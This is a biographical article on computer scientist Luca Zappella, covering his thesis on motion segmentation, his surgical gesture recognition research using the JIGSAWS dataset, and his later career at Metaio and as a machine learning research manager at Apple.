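# Luca Zappella: from computer vision research to managing machine learning research at Apple

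## Education and doctoral research on motion in video

Luca Zappella is a computer scientist who manages machine learning research at Apple. He began in computer vision, which involves extracting information from images. He studied computer science in Italy, worked for a few years, and then took VIBOT, a master's in vision and robotics. In 2011 he completed a doctorate at the University of Girona, in Spain. He then spent a couple of years as a postdoctoral fellow at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, moved to the augmented-reality firm Metaio, and by September 2018 had joined an artificial intelligence research team at Apple. Most of this outline comes from his own account in *An interview with Luca Zappella* (2018), published online by ViCOROB, Girona's computer vision and robotics group.

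Zappella named no Italian university there. His entry on The Org, a website of company organisation charts, lists a bachelor's and a master's in computer science from the University of Milan. The entry omits VIBOT but otherwise fits his account. It cites no document for the Milan degrees, so the evidence for them is weaker than for the doctorate, which has a university record. His thesis, *Manifold clustering for motion segmentation*, is dated 30 June 2011. Zappella told ViCOROB that he did the doctorate with Xavier Lladó and Joaquim Salvi, who both co-authored his papers of the period. A machine-generated online profile lists a Stanford doctorate and a job at Google, but the Girona record and his papers contradict it.

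### Sorting moving points

A program that tracks a few hundred points through a video, such as the corners of windows and the edges of cars, produces a path, or trajectory, for each point. Motion segmentation sorts these trajectories into groups, one for each moving object. Robotics and video surveillance use it, as does structure from motion, the reconstruction of a three-dimensional scene from a moving image. Most structure-from-motion algorithms can handle only one motion at a time, so the motions have to be separated first.

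Zappella's doctoral work started from a survey of existing techniques, *Motion Segmentation* (Zappella, Lladó and Salvi, 2008), written for a Catalan artificial intelligence conference. In a book from the same years, the three wrote that most algorithms "still fall far behind human perception" and named Local Subspace Affinity among the most promising techniques. Zappella spent nearly all the rest of his work at Girona trying to fix that technique's shortcomings.

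The mathematics begins with a table of numbers called the trajectory matrix, W. If the video has F frames and the program follows P points, W has 2F rows and P columns. Each column is the trajectory of one point, made up of its horizontal and vertical positions in every frame. The rank of W is the number of independent columns, which is the smallest number of columns from which one can build all the others by scaling and adding.

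For a single rigid object the rank is very low. Assume an affine camera, a simplified model that ignores the way distant things look smaller. In any one frame, this camera places a point with three-dimensional coordinates (X, Y, Z) at

x = a₁X + a₂Y + a₃Z + a₄

y = b₁X + b₂Y + b₃Z + b₄

The eight coefficients change from frame to frame as the object turns and shifts, but within a frame they are the same for every point on the object. Each point has its own coordinates (X, Y, Z), which stay fixed over time because they are measured relative to the object. W is therefore a product, W = M · S, where M (2F × 4) holds the coefficients and S (4 × P) holds the shape, with one column (X, Y, Z, 1) per point. This means W has rank at most 4. Each trajectory is a point in a space of 2F dimensions, and all the trajectories of one rigid object lie in the same flat subspace through the origin, which has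 at most four dimensions.

If, for example, a 30-frame video has 60 tracked points on a car and 40 on a bus, W is a 60 by 100 matrix. A matrix of that size can have rank 60, but the car's columns span at most four dimensions and the bus's at most another four, so the rank of W is at most 8. With N objects, the limit is 4N. Segmentation then means finding the subspaces and deciding which columns belong to each, and this is the "manifold clustering" of the thesis title.

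In practice, a tracker misplaces each point by a fraction of a pixel. These random errors push every column slightly out of its subspace, each in its own direction, so the measured matrix will almost certainly have rank 60. Its singular values measure how much of the matrix lies along each independent direction. At most 8 of the 60 would be above zero without noise, but noise makes all of them positive, so someone has to choose a threshold to separate the values produced by motion from those produced by noise. Objects that move in related ways make this harder because they shrink some of the values produced by motion. Zappella, Provenzi and colleagues observed in *Adaptive Motion Segmentation Algorithm Based on the Principal Angles Configuration* (2010) that the spectrum becomes smooth and a threshold is difficult to place.

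### Local Subspace Affinity and its weak step

Yan and Pollefeys had proposed Local Subspace Affinity in 2006. Zappella, Lladó and Salvi, in *Enhanced Model Selection for Motion Segmentation* (2009), set it out in six steps:

1. Build the trajectory matrix W.
2. Estimate its rank, r.
3. Project every trajectory from 2F dimensions down to the unit sphere in r dimensions.
4. For each trajectory, find its nearest neighbours in the new space and fit a small subspace to the group. Close neighbours usually sit on the same object.
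5. Compare the small subspaces pair by pair and record the results in an affinity matrix, where a high number means that two trajectories have similar subspaces.
6. Cluster the affinity matrix to get the groups.

Everything after step 2 depends on r. The original method picks the r that minimises

λ²ᵣ₊₁ / (λ²₁ + … + λ²ᵣ) + k·r

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the singular values in descending order. The fraction gets small once r covers the large singular values, while k·r is a penalty on every extra dimension. The trouble is k. It ought to be larger for noisier videos, and the user seldom knows the noise in advance. On one video with two motions, whose true rank could be at most 8, Zappella and colleagues got a rank of 57 with k at 10⁻¹², 8 with k at 10⁻⁷, and 3 with k at 10⁻⁴·⁷⁵. At 57 every trajectory appears unrelated to every other, and at 3 they all appear alike. Either way the clustering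 has nothing to work with. Tron and Vidal, who built the standard benchmark of the time, Hopkins155, dropped the formula altogether and fixed r at four times the number of motions. Their rule needs that number as an input, and it assumes that all the objects are rigid.

Enhanced Model Selection, Zappella's change, keeps the formula and automates the choice of k. The idea is to run steps 2 to 5 with different values of k and judge each by the affinity matrix that comes out. A useful matrix has many high entries, for pairs of points on the same object, many low entries, for pairs on different objects, and some in between. A useless one has nearly the same value everywhere. Entropy, a standard measure of how widely values spread, tells the two apart:

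E(A) = −Σ I · log₂ I

Here I stands for the histogram of the entries of the affinity matrix A. The method picks the k with the highest entropy.

Trying every k would be slow, but a handful of values is enough to find the entropy peak. As k grows, r falls, the small subspaces move closer together, and the affinities climb from uniformly low to uniformly high. Subspaces from the same motion move together faster than subspaces from different motions, so the two kinds of pair separate most clearly in the middle of the range. Entropy therefore rises to one peak and then falls, with no smaller peaks where a search could stop early. *Rank estimation of trajectory matrix in motion segmentation* (2009), a short letter by Zappella, Lladó and Salvi, presents the same method and also reports the errors separately by number of motions.

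The tests used real videos from Hopkins155 and 30-frame synthetic videos of rotating and sliding cubes, with 26 points on each cube. The synthetic set had 20 clean sequences with two to five motions. Both sets also included copies with six levels of added noise, up to a standard deviation of 3 pixels. The percentages are the average share of points assigned to the wrong group.

| Test data | Original formula | Enhanced Model Selection |
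|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 140 videos | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| Hopkins155, two motions | 6.6% | 3.3% |
| Hopkins155, three motions | 21.2% | 17.8% |
| Hopkins155, all videos | 10.0% | 6.6% |
| Hopkins155, originals and noisy copies | 17.3% | 9.7% |

(The conference paper counts 155 real videos and the letter 156, with no effect on the overall averages.)

Zappella and colleagues tuned the old formula, trying several values of k and reporting the one with the lowest average error, but did not tune their own method. Even so, their method's advantage grew with noise, from 3.3 percentage points on the original real videos to 12.2 points at the highest noise level. On the synthetic set, the worst single result fell from 60% to 10%.

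With three motions, the method still put more than one point in six in the wrong group. The old formula was also a fairly weak baseline. A table that Zappella and colleagues published a year later lists errors of 3.45% on two motions and 9.71% on three for Tron and Vidal's fixed rule. The 2009 method therefore roughly matched the fixed rule on two motions and did far worse on three, though it did not use the number of motions to set the rank.

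### Counting the motions and measuring angles

Clustering normally requires knowing how many groups to make, and choosing r automatically does not supply that number. In *Enhanced Local Subspace Affinity for feature-based motion segmentation*, Zappella, Lladó and colleagues (2011) combined a new rank selection with an estimate of the number of motions from a spectrum of eigenvalues. The general principle comes from graph theory, with trajectories as dots and affinities as links between them. If the dots form separate clumps with no links between clumps, the graph Laplacian, a matrix derived from the links, has exactly one zero eigenvalue per clump. In real data, links also connect the clumps and some zeros become small positive numbers, so the method has to determine which eigenvalues are small enough to count. The thesis abstract lists such a tool for estimating the number of motions among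 its contributions.

Zappella and colleagues acknowledged in the 2010 paper that the entropy rule also had flaws. Its refined version tended to underestimate the rank, and it failed in the ideal case, where the affinity matrix contains only two values. Two values fill just two bars of a histogram, which keeps the entropy low, so a blurrier matrix can score higher than a perfect one.

Their replacement used the principal angles between subspaces directly. The smallest principal angle is the angle between the two closest directions, one from each subspace. The next is defined the same way, using only directions at right angles to those already chosen. Two planes that cross in ordinary space share a line, so their first principal angle is zero and their second is the angle between the planes. In an ideal video, the angles between subspaces of the same object would be near 0 degrees, and those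 between different, perpendicular subspaces would be near 90 degrees.

In practice the angles depend on r. They all shrink towards zero when r is too small, approach 90 degrees when it is too large, and fluctuate in between. Zappella and colleagues smoothed these fluctuations by fitting a cubic curve to each angle across the candidate values of r. For each principal angle in turn, they then chose the r that best separated the small angles from the large ones, rather than trying to find the true rank. They measured the separation with a score that rises as the two groups move apart and falls as either group spreads out.

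They also changed how an angle θ becomes an affinity. Earlier measures, such as the squared cosine, have a fixed shape and always drop fastest at 45 degrees, wherever the actual angles lie. The new one was

exp( −((β − 1)/β) · (θ/α)^β )

which drops fastest at θ = α. The method sets α to the centre of the angles it has measured and makes the curve steeper, through β, when the two groups are well apart. A mistake in r then does less damage, because the curve moves with the data.

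The gain was large. The average error on Hopkins155 was 1.25% (0.96% on videos with two motions and 2.22% on those with three), and 134 of the 155 videos had an error below 1%. On synthetic videos with up to five motions, the average error stayed below 1%. The closest competing method, sparse subspace clustering, had errors on Hopkins155 of 0.82% for two motions and 2.45% for three. Weighted by the number of videos, its average was about 1.19%, so the two methods were nearly equal in accuracy.

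That accuracy came with two drawbacks. The algorithm requires the number of motions as input, because it tries values of r up to eight times that number and ends with a clustering step that makes a set number of groups. It was also very slow, taking 147,600 seconds (41 hours) to run the whole benchmark on a four-core machine, with 97% of that time spent on curve fitting. Zappella and colleagues named computing time as the first thing to reduce in future work. Slowness was a common complaint about the field. In *Fast Rigid Motion Segmentation via Incrementally-Complex Local Models*, Flores-Mangas and Jepson (2013) wrote that recent methods achieved their accuracy through heavy computation, and proposed a method that reduced the computation by two or three orders of magnitude with little loss of accuracy.

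### Correcting the groups by rebuilding the scene

All of these methods segment first and leave three-dimensional reconstruction for later. The last part of the thesis addresses both problems together. In *Simultaneous motion segmentation and Structure from Motion*, Zappella, Del Bue and colleagues (2011) started from an existing segmentation with some points in the wrong group and corrected it while solving for the shape of the scene.

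The structure of the product W = M · S makes this possible. With a car and a bus, M has eight columns, four for each object, and S has eight rows. A point on the car needs only the car's four rows, so the other four entries in its column of S are zero. A correct S is therefore sparse, meaning largely zeros, and a point in the wrong group breaks the pattern. The method also assumes an orthographic camera, a stricter relative of the affine one, which provides another check because the coefficients for each frame must describe a rotation. Points from one rigid object can satisfy that condition, but a mixture of points from two objects generally cannot.

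M and S are both unknown and are multiplied together, so the problem is bilinear, meaning that it becomes linear in one when the other is fixed. The algorithm imposes sparsity and the rotation condition in each iteration. It outputs a corrected segmentation, the three-dimensional structure of the moving objects, and a camera matrix for every motion in every frame. Zappella and colleagues tested it mainly on synthetic sequences and called its application to Hopkins155 preliminary, so the evidence on real video was limited in 2011.

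The journal article *Joint estimation of segmentation and structure from motion* (2013) extended the method to videos in which the tracker loses some points partway through. In each round, the algorithm now uses the rotation conditions to estimate the shape and fill in the missing positions. It then uses the sparsity test to flag trajectories that seem to be in the wrong group, and moves each one to the right motion or discards it as an outlier. The article reports consistent improvements over earlier approaches on synthetic and real data.

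## Surgical gesture recognition at Johns Hopkins

After his doctorate, Zappella moved to Johns Hopkins University, where his research shifted from tracking objects such as cars and cubes to identifying surgeons' hand gestures. He joined the group of René Vidal, who had helped build the Hopkins155 benchmark, at the Center for Imaging Science. His main collaborators were Benjamín Béjar, also in Vidal's group, and Gregory Hager, from the Laboratory for Computational Sensing and Robotics. In *Discovering the Language of Surgery*, a lecture about the project, Vidal credited Zappella as a postdoc.

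Zappella probably held the fellowship from the second half of 2011 until some time in 2013. The Org lists no dates for it, but the "couple of years" he mentioned to ViCOROB came after his thesis of June 2011. He still gave Johns Hopkins as his affiliation on a paper presented in September 2013, though affiliations on papers can lag behind a move.

Nearly all the surviving work from these years concerns surgery. An exception is *Visual Dictionary Learning for Joint Object Categorization and Segmentation* (Jain, Zappella and colleagues, 2012), which combined learning a dictionary of visual elements with training the classifier that uses it to label objects in an image. Earlier programs had often kept these two steps separate.

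### The question and the recordings

A surgeon using a robot such as the da Vinci sits at a console and moves instruments inside the patient through small incisions. This takes a long time to learn, and Vidal argued that the field lacked fair and objective criteria for judging skill. His group compared surgery to speech. A procedure consists of tasks such as suturing, a task consists of gestures such as positioning the needle or pulling the suture, and the gestures follow a kind of grammar. A program that could split a recording into gestures might then assess each one and give a trainee feedback without an expert present.

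Most earlier programs identified gestures from kinematic data, meaning the positions, angles and speeds that the robot records. Video is harder for a program to interpret, but it shows things that the robot's sensors don't record, such as where the tissue is and whether the gripper is holding the needle. Zappella and his colleagues asked whether video alone could identify gestures as well as kinematic data.

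They used recordings of eight surgeons, from novices to experts, doing three exercises on a da Vinci surgical robot. *Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) describes the exercises. In suturing, the surgeon passes a needle four times through artificial tissue with a line marking the incision. In needle passing, the surgeon takes a threaded needle through small metal hoops. In knot tying, the surgeon ties two sutures around a flexible tube.

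Each surgeon was supposed to do each exercise five times, for 40 trials per exercise. Some recordings were lost to data corruption, according to *Motion analysis of the JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set*. That left 39 trials of suturing, 26 of needle passing and 36 of knot tying, each about two minutes long. The robot recorded 78 kinematic variables 30 times a second, and the camera recorded video at the same rate. Annotators marked the gestures by hand, using a list of 15.

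The group tested its programs in two ways. One test holds out the same attempt by every surgeon, such as everyone's third try at suturing, so the program has already trained on other recordings of the same people. The leave-one-user-out test holds out all of one surgeon's recordings. It is harder and closer to how a training hospital would use such a program, because the program would not have trained on recordings of new trainees.

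### Three ways to classify a clip

Béjar, Zappella and Vidal published their first results in 2012, in a conference paper that won a best paper award. They simplified the problem by assuming that someone had already cut each video into single-gesture clips, so the program only had to name the gesture in each. They tried three methods.

A linear dynamical system treats a clip as the output of a small machine with a hidden state:

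z(t+1) = A·z(t) + B·v(t)

I(t) = C₀ + C·z(t) + w(t)

Here I(t) is frame t, written as a long list of pixel values, and z(t) is the hidden state, a much shorter list. C₀ is the average image, and C determines how each number in the state alters the picture. A determines how the state changes from one frame to the next, while v and w are random noise. Fitting the equations to a clip gives an A that summarises its motion and a C that summarises its appearance.

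To compare two clips, the program has to compare their models, and it cannot simply subtract one set of matrices from the other. Reordering the numbers in the hidden state changes A and C but leaves the video the same. The solution uses principal angles, which Zappella knew from his doctoral work. Without the noise and the average image, the frames of a clip are C·z(0), C·A·z(0), C·A²·z(0) and so on. All the videos that one model can produce therefore lie in a single flat subspace, and the principal angles θ₁, θ₂, … between two such subspaces measure how far apart the models are. Two formulas turn the angles into a distance:

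Martin: d² = −ln(cos²θ₁ · cos²θ₂ · …)

Frobenius: d² = 2·(sin²θ₁ + sin²θ₂ + …)

If the subspaces of two models meet at angles of 0 and 60 degrees, the squared cosines are 1 and 0.25, so the squared Martin distance is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. The squared sines are 0 and 0.75, and the squared Frobenius distance is twice their sum, or 1.5. These distances are close, but if the second angle grows to 89 degrees, the squared Martin distance rises to about 8.1 and the squared Frobenius distance only to about 2.0. A single mismatched direction can therefore dominate the Martin distance, while it can add at most 2 to the squared Frobenius distance. A classifier can then give a new clip the label of its nearest neighbours, or use the distances in a support vector machine, a standard method that separates two classes by the widest possible margin.

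The bag-of-features method finds points where the image changes sharply in both space and time, such as the tip of an instrument as it reverses direction. It describes the small block of video around each point and sorts the descriptions from all the training clips into a few hundred clusters, called visual words. It then represents each clip as a histogram of how often each word occurs. Two clips of someone pulling a suture should contain similar words in similar proportions. The histogram ignores the order of events. It also omits where in the picture the words occurred, which Vidal later named as a weakness of the approach.

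Multiple kernel learning combines the two. A kernel is a function that measures how similar two clips are, and the method adds up several of them with weights:

k(x, y) = μ₁·k₁(x, y) + μ₂·k₂(x, y)

The program learns the weights μ together with the classifier. Suppose two clips show different gestures but have a similarity of 0.9 in their visual words and 0.2 in their dynamics. With equal weights of 0.5, their combined similarity is 0.55. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, it drops to 0.34, which makes the clips easier for the classifier to separate. During training, the program searches for weights that make different gestures easier to separate across the whole set of clips.

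The journal article *Surgical gesture classification from video and kinematic data* (Zappella, Béjar and colleagues, 2013) extended the work. A linear dynamical system works on any series of measurements, so the researchers could replace the pixels with the 78 kinematic variables and add the result as another kernel. The table gives classification accuracies that Vidal later presented for this line of work. The kinematic column uses linear dynamical systems, the video column combines these with visual words, and the last column combines all the kinematic and video methods.

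| Exercise and test | Kinematic data | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing, known surgeons | 87.25% | 91.79% | 93.95% |
| Suturing, unseen surgeon | 74.95% | 81.17% | 86.56% |
| Needle passing, known surgeons | 78.77% | 77.84% | 86.04% |
| Needle passing, unseen surgeon | 67.28% | 66.88% | 80.16% |
| Knot tying, known surgeons | 85.07% | 90.76% | 92.76% |
| Knot tying, unseen surgeon | 78.89% | 86.70% | 90.38% |

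Video did at least as well as kinematic data on suturing and knot tying, and came within a point of it on needle passing. The comparison was slightly uneven, because two methods were used on video and only one on kinematic data. With linear dynamical systems alone, video and kinematic data were nearly equal on suturing with known surgeons (87.15% and 87.25%), but video was about ten points behind on needle passing. Much of video's success therefore came from the visual words. The kinematic baseline was still respectable, beating the sparse hidden Markov model, an earlier method from the same university, on suturing by about 8 points with known surgeons and 14 with unseen ones.

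For surgeons who were not in the training data, accuracy from video fell by about 11 percentage points on suturing and needle passing and by 4 on knot tying, and accuracy from kinematic data fell slightly more. Combining the two sources helped most with these surgeons. On needle passing, the share of gestures identified rose from about two-thirds with either source alone to four-fifths with both. A gain that large suggests that the two sources led to different mistakes.

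### Finding where gestures begin and end

*Surgical Gesture Segmentation and Recognition* (2013), by Lingling Tao, Zappella, Hager and Vidal, dropped the assumption that the clips come already cut, because nobody has marked the boundaries between gestures in a real recording. Tao, a member of Vidal's group, led the paper. The program takes a whole trial and labels every frame with a gesture, which also determines where each gesture starts and stops.

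The program gives a score to every possible way of labelling the trial and picks the labelling with the highest total. The model behind it is a conditional random field, a standard tool for labelling sequences, and the score has four parts:

E = λ₁·(frame scores) + λ₂·(frame transitions) + λ₃·(segment scores) + λ₄·(segment transitions)

A frame score measures how well a label fits a single frame. It depends on the 78 variables at that instant for kinematic data, or on the visual words in the surrounding 25 frames for video. A segment score measures how well a label fits a whole stretch of frames, using all the visual words in the stretch or the average of its kinematic data. Frame scores respond to detail, but one odd moment can easily distort them. Segment scores cover the complete gesture but require roughly correct boundaries.

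The transition parts come from counting how often one gesture follows another in the training data. If a gesture lasts three seconds on average, or 90 frames, only one frame in 90 is followed by a different gesture. The program adds up logarithms of probabilities, so staying in the gesture subtracts about 0.01 from the score per frame, and leaving it subtracts at least 4.5. A single stray label in the middle of a gesture requires two switches. If the other gesture is about as long on average, those switches subtract at least 9 before weighting, and the label will be kept only if the evidence for it is very strong. Neighbouring segments always have different labels, because two with the same label would be one segment. The segment transitions therefore reflect the order of gestures in the task, such as how often pushing the needle through tissue follows positioning it.

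In training, Tao and colleagues aimed to find values for the four weights λ that score the correct labelling of each trial higher than any wrong one, by a margin that grows with the wrong one's share of mislabelled frames. A two-minute trial has too many possible labellings to check one by one, so the program built the best labelling up to each point from the best labellings up to earlier points. To save time, it did this only at every tenth frame and limited each segment to 400 frames, about 13 seconds. Training took around four hours, and labelling a new trial took about a minute.

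For suturing by surgeons in its training data, the program labelled 79.04% of frames correctly from video, 80.99% from kinematic data and 82.81% from both. In the leave-one-user-out test, accuracy fell to 71.76% with video alone and 72.60% with both, so adding kinematic data improved it by less than one percentage point.

Combining frame and segment scores clearly helped with video. On suturing by known surgeons, frame scores alone gave 76.51% and segment scores alone 65.83%. With kinematic data, the simpler frame model reached 81.62%, slightly better than the combined model. Tao and colleagues suggested that averaging the kinematic data over a segment was too crude, since an instrument that moves left and then back right has nearly the same average velocity as one that stays still. The best result with both video and kinematic data was only 1.2 points better than the kinematic frame model.

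Combining video and kinematic data generally improved results, but not for needle passing by unseen surgeons. Video alone gave 60.39%, kinematic data alone gave 52.39%, and the two together gave 57.08%. The program uses data from the surgeons in its training set to learn how much weight to give each score. If kinematic data were a good guide for those surgeons but the new surgeon moved differently, the program would give the kinematic scores too much weight. That would explain why adding kinematic data lowered the result, though Tao and colleagues did not investigate it.

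In one plotted suturing trial, most of the errors were near the switches between gestures, where the program changed label slightly too early or too late. Some of these errors may occur because the program works in steps of ten frames. The program also never recognised one rare gesture, loosening more suture, because there were too few examples to learn from.

Having to find the boundaries reduced accuracy. When the 2012 method with visual words received the correct boundaries, it labelled 84.87% of suturing frames correctly for known surgeons, about six points more than the new program did from video. Accuracy also dropped more for unseen surgeons. The drop was between 2 and 7 points with both sources and known boundaries, and between 10 and 20 points without the boundaries. In his lecture, Vidal used the same gap as an argument for moving to deep learning, in which a neural network learns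 its own features from the data.

### JIGSAWS and its critics

The recordings have stayed in use longer than the algorithms. *JHU-ISI Gesture and Skill Assessment Working Set (JIGSAWS)* (Gao, Vedula and colleagues, 2014) described them as a dataset for other researchers. Zappella, Tao and Béjar were among its authors. The public version contains the video, the kinematic data and the gesture labels. It also lists each surgeon as novice, intermediate or expert, based on hours of practice on the robot, and includes an experienced surgeon's rating of each trial on a scale from 6 to 30. *A Dataset and Benchmarks for Segmentation and Recognition of Gestures* (Ahmidi, Tao and colleagues, 2017) added benchmarks for comparing methods on the data. Zappella, who had left Johns Hopkins by then, was the seventh of its ten authors.

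In 2024, Hendricks and colleagues at the University of Florida published what they believed to be the first statistical analysis of the dataset itself. They found that the experience labels hardly matched the ratings. In suturing, intermediates averaged 25.1, well above novices (17.5) and experts (16.3). In needle passing, novices had the highest average and experts the lowest. Ratings rose with experience only in knot tying, from 10.7 for novices to 17.1 for intermediates and 17.7 for experts.

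They suggested that being unable to move the camera may have hampered the experienced surgeons most, and that the exercises may be too unlike real surgery. The single surgeon who did all the ratings could also have been unreliable, but the ratings correlated with how the instruments moved, so pure guesswork is unlikely.

The small dataset limits this criticism too. The statistical test treats trials as independent, but the same eight people produced all of them, and only two of those people were intermediates. If those two happened to be good at suturing, that could explain the odd result. The knot-tying figures also make it hard to accept the paper's broad claim that performance in JIGSAWS is unrelated to training hours.

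The warning about skill assessment remains serious. Hendricks and colleagues list several programs that predict the experience labels with 100% accuracy after training on other trials by the same surgeons. A program could achieve that by recognising each surgeon's way of moving, without measuring skill.

This problem mostly doesn't affect Zappella's papers, because their methods predict gestures, and Hendricks and colleagues did not evaluate the gesture labels. According to *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention*, researchers later corrected 12 errors in the gesture labels for the suturing trials. There were 39 of these trials with about 20 gestures in each, so the errors affected roughly 1.5% of the gestures, too few to overturn the main findings.

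Accuracy on JIGSAWS has risen a good deal since 2013. *Surgical Gesture Recognition in Laparoscopic Tasks Based on the Transformer Network* reports that most researchers now compare their methods on suturing in the leave-one-user-out test. *A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos*, published in 2023, reports an accuracy of 90.1% for the best earlier method using only video and 87.5% for a new system designed for real operations. Tao and colleagues had reached 71.76% from video with an unseen surgeon. The tests differ, so this is only a rough comparison with what was possible during Zappella's fellowship.

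By 2026 researchers were using JIGSAWS more as a starting point than as the main challenge. *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery with Multimodal Attention* had already pointed to its small size, uniform exercises and fixed camera. *SurgFusion-Net* (2026) adds that it cannot reproduce the moving tissue and frequent camera adjustments of a real operation, and the researchers tested their skill-assessment system on two new clinical datasets as well as JIGSAWS. For *The Collection of a Real-World, Large-Scale Dataset for Automated Skill Evaluation* (2026), a team ran known skill-assessment methods on 103 JIGSAWS trials to check that its software worked, then recorded nurses changing dressings.

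Gesture recognition is now being applied to real operations. *End to End AI System for Surgical Gesture Sequence Recognition* (2025) uses video of the nerve-sparing step of robotic prostate removal. Ten minutes of this video contain about 270 gestures of around two seconds each, roughly twice as many per minute as a JIGSAWS suturing trial. The paper uses the sequence of gestures to predict how patients will fare afterwards. Newer training datasets are also much larger. For *SHands*, Ma and dos Santos (2026) used five cameras to film 52 people making incisions and suturing, and labelled 15 gestures and eight types of trainee error.

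## From Metaio to research manager at Apple

After Johns Hopkins, Zappella left university research for Metaio, a company in Munich that made augmented-reality software, which draws computer graphics over a live camera picture. To keep a virtual lamp standing on a real table, the program has to calculate in every frame where the camera is and how the surfaces around it lie. This is close to the structure-from-motion problem in his thesis, but the program has to solve it within a fraction of a second.

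The Org lists him at Metaio as a senior research engineer specialising in computer vision and augmented reality. He told ViCOROB that he had decided to move to industry and worked at Metaio as a researcher. Neither source gives dates, but he probably started in 2013, when his fellowship ended, or soon after. This is the least documented stage of his career, and no known papers or patents show what he worked on.

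*Apple quietly bought an unusual startup* (Lorenzetti, 2015) traces Metaio to a 2003 Volkswagen project and reports that it had about 1,000 customers and 150,000 users in 30 countries. In May 2015, Metaio stopped taking new orders and cancelled its user conference in San Francisco. A document then emerged confirming that all its shares had been transferred to Apple on 21 or 22 May.

Zappella probably joined Apple when it bought Metaio, but no source documents this. In the 2018 interview he named Apple straight after Metaio. But the interview took place more than three years after the sale, so he could also have left Metaio earlier or applied to Apple later. Apple released its own augmented-reality toolkit, ARKit, in 2017, but none of his listed papers from Apple is about augmented reality, so his research there doesn't settle how he joined.

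### Manager in Barcelona

In 2018 ViCOROB gave his title as researcher, and he said his working days had many meetings "but also enough time for development". The Org now lists him as a Machine Learning Research Manager in Barcelona, but it doesn't date the change or place him on Apple's organisation chart. It is not known how many people he manages, who they are or whom he reports to.

Zappella very likely belongs to Apple's machine learning research team in Barcelona. In a flyer for internships there, Apple (2024) cited two "publications by the team", one of which was a paper on activation steering that he co-wrote. The flyer offered two places on generative models and on ways to interpret, control and edit them, and a third on spatial audio. Apple's job adverts for Barcelona also list subjects similar to those of his papers. *AI/ML - Machine Learning Researcher (Robust and Fair ML)*, from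 2024 or earlier, listed introspection (examining what goes on inside a network), robustness, generalisation and fairness. *AIML - Machine Learning Researcher - MLR* (2026) listed introspection, robustness and next-generation architectures.

It is less certain that Zappella belongs to the research group under Samy Bengio, who headed part of the Google Brain team before moving to Apple. Bengio has been senior director of machine learning research at Apple since 2021, according to *Samy Bengio*, a profile from EPFL, the Swiss university where he is an adjunct professor. When Apple hired him, Reuters (2021) reported that he would probably lead a new AI research unit. By then Zappella had been in an Apple research team for more than two years, so he would have had to move into Bengio's group later.

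No source names Zappella as a member of Bengio's group, but there are some signs that he joined it. An October 2024 advert for a Barcelona internship, *Intern in Machine Learning Research*, described the team as led by Bengio. Rodríguez López, who co-wrote eight of Zappella's papers under the name Pau Rodriguez, states on his website that he works full time under Bengio. Zappella also reposted a hiring notice for the group's Paris branch. But colleagues from different teams often write papers together, and reposting a job notice takes little effort.

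John Giannandrea, Apple's head of machine learning and AI strategy, oversaw Bengio's unit until a reorganisation at the end of 2025. On 1 December Apple (2025) announced that Giannandrea was stepping down and that Amar Subramanya would lead machine learning research, the company's foundation models, and AI safety and evaluation. Subramanya had spent 16 years at Google, where he became head of engineering for the Gemini assistant, before moving to Microsoft. He reports to Craig Federighi, Apple's software chief. Smith (2025), in *Meet Amar Subramanya, the 46-year-old Google and Microsoft veteran*, counted this among Apple's most consequential leadership changes since it launched Apple Intelligence. If Zappella's job title reflects his place in the company, he now works in Subramanya's organisation, several levels down.

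Bengio seems to have kept his position. An advert posted on 18 December, *Machine learning researcher, mlr (barcelona)*, still named him as the team's leader. In April 2026 Laguna, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, announced that she had joined his team as an intern. The June 2026 advert for Barcelona names no leader, so it doesn't show whether he still leads the team.

Apple was losing AI researchers at the time, but Zappella apparently stayed. Bloomberg's *Apple Loses More AI Researchers and Siri Executive in New Exits* (2026) named four who had left within a few weeks, and he was not one of them. Apple's schedule for a major conference that spring, *International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) 2026*, is better evidence because it gives the affiliations of outside co-authors in brackets and gives none for Zappella.

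### Xavier Suau and Nicholas Apostoloff

At Apple, Zappella has published most often with his colleague Xavier Suau. Suau's entry on The Org starts with a master's in aeronautics from the French engineering school ISAE-SUPAERO and includes a job as a navigation engineer at Thales Avionics. He did his doctorate at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona, on analysing the human body from depth images, in which each pixel records a distance from the camera. He co-founded a computer vision company, Fezoo Labs, and taught mathematics at the Spanish university UNED from 2012 to 2015. The entry lists him as a senior research scientist at Apple in the Barcelona area. The 2026 conference schedule also includes him without an outside affiliation.

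According to his entry on The Org, Nicholas Apostoloff studied systems engineering at the Australian National University and took a doctorate in computer vision at Oxford. In the film industry, he led research on motion capture at ImageMovers Digital and worked on capturing actors' facial performances at Digital Domain. He was then chief scientist at Blue River Technology, which applies robotics and computer vision to farming. He joined Apple in August 2015, three months after the Metaio purchase, and became a senior machine learning manager. Apple's *International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) 2025* lists him for that summer's conference, again without an outside affiliation. This is the latest evidence that he is still there, and it is older than the evidence for the other two.

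All three had therefore worked on computer vision before Apple, and each had experience of extracting shape or movement from images.

### Author lists as evidence of his role

ML Anthology, an online index of machine learning papers, lists 16 publications by Zappella, 15 of them from his years at Apple. The index omits many conferences and journals, including those that published most of his earlier work, but it still gives a fair idea of whom he works with.

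| | 2020–2022 | 2023 | 2024–2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zappella's Apple papers | 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| With Suau | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| With Apostoloff | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| With both | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Zappella as last author | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Apostoloff as last author | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Suau as last author | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Two other colleagues, Rodríguez López with eight papers and Arno Blaas with seven, appear more often than Apostoloff. Apostoloff was most involved at the start, when he, Suau and Zappella co-authored every paper.

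Zappella was usually the first author on his papers at Girona, but he is never first on the Apple papers. In machine learning, the first author is normally the person who did most of the work, and the last is a senior person who supervised the project or runs the group. Zappella was the last author on four papers in 2023, which fits his title of manager.

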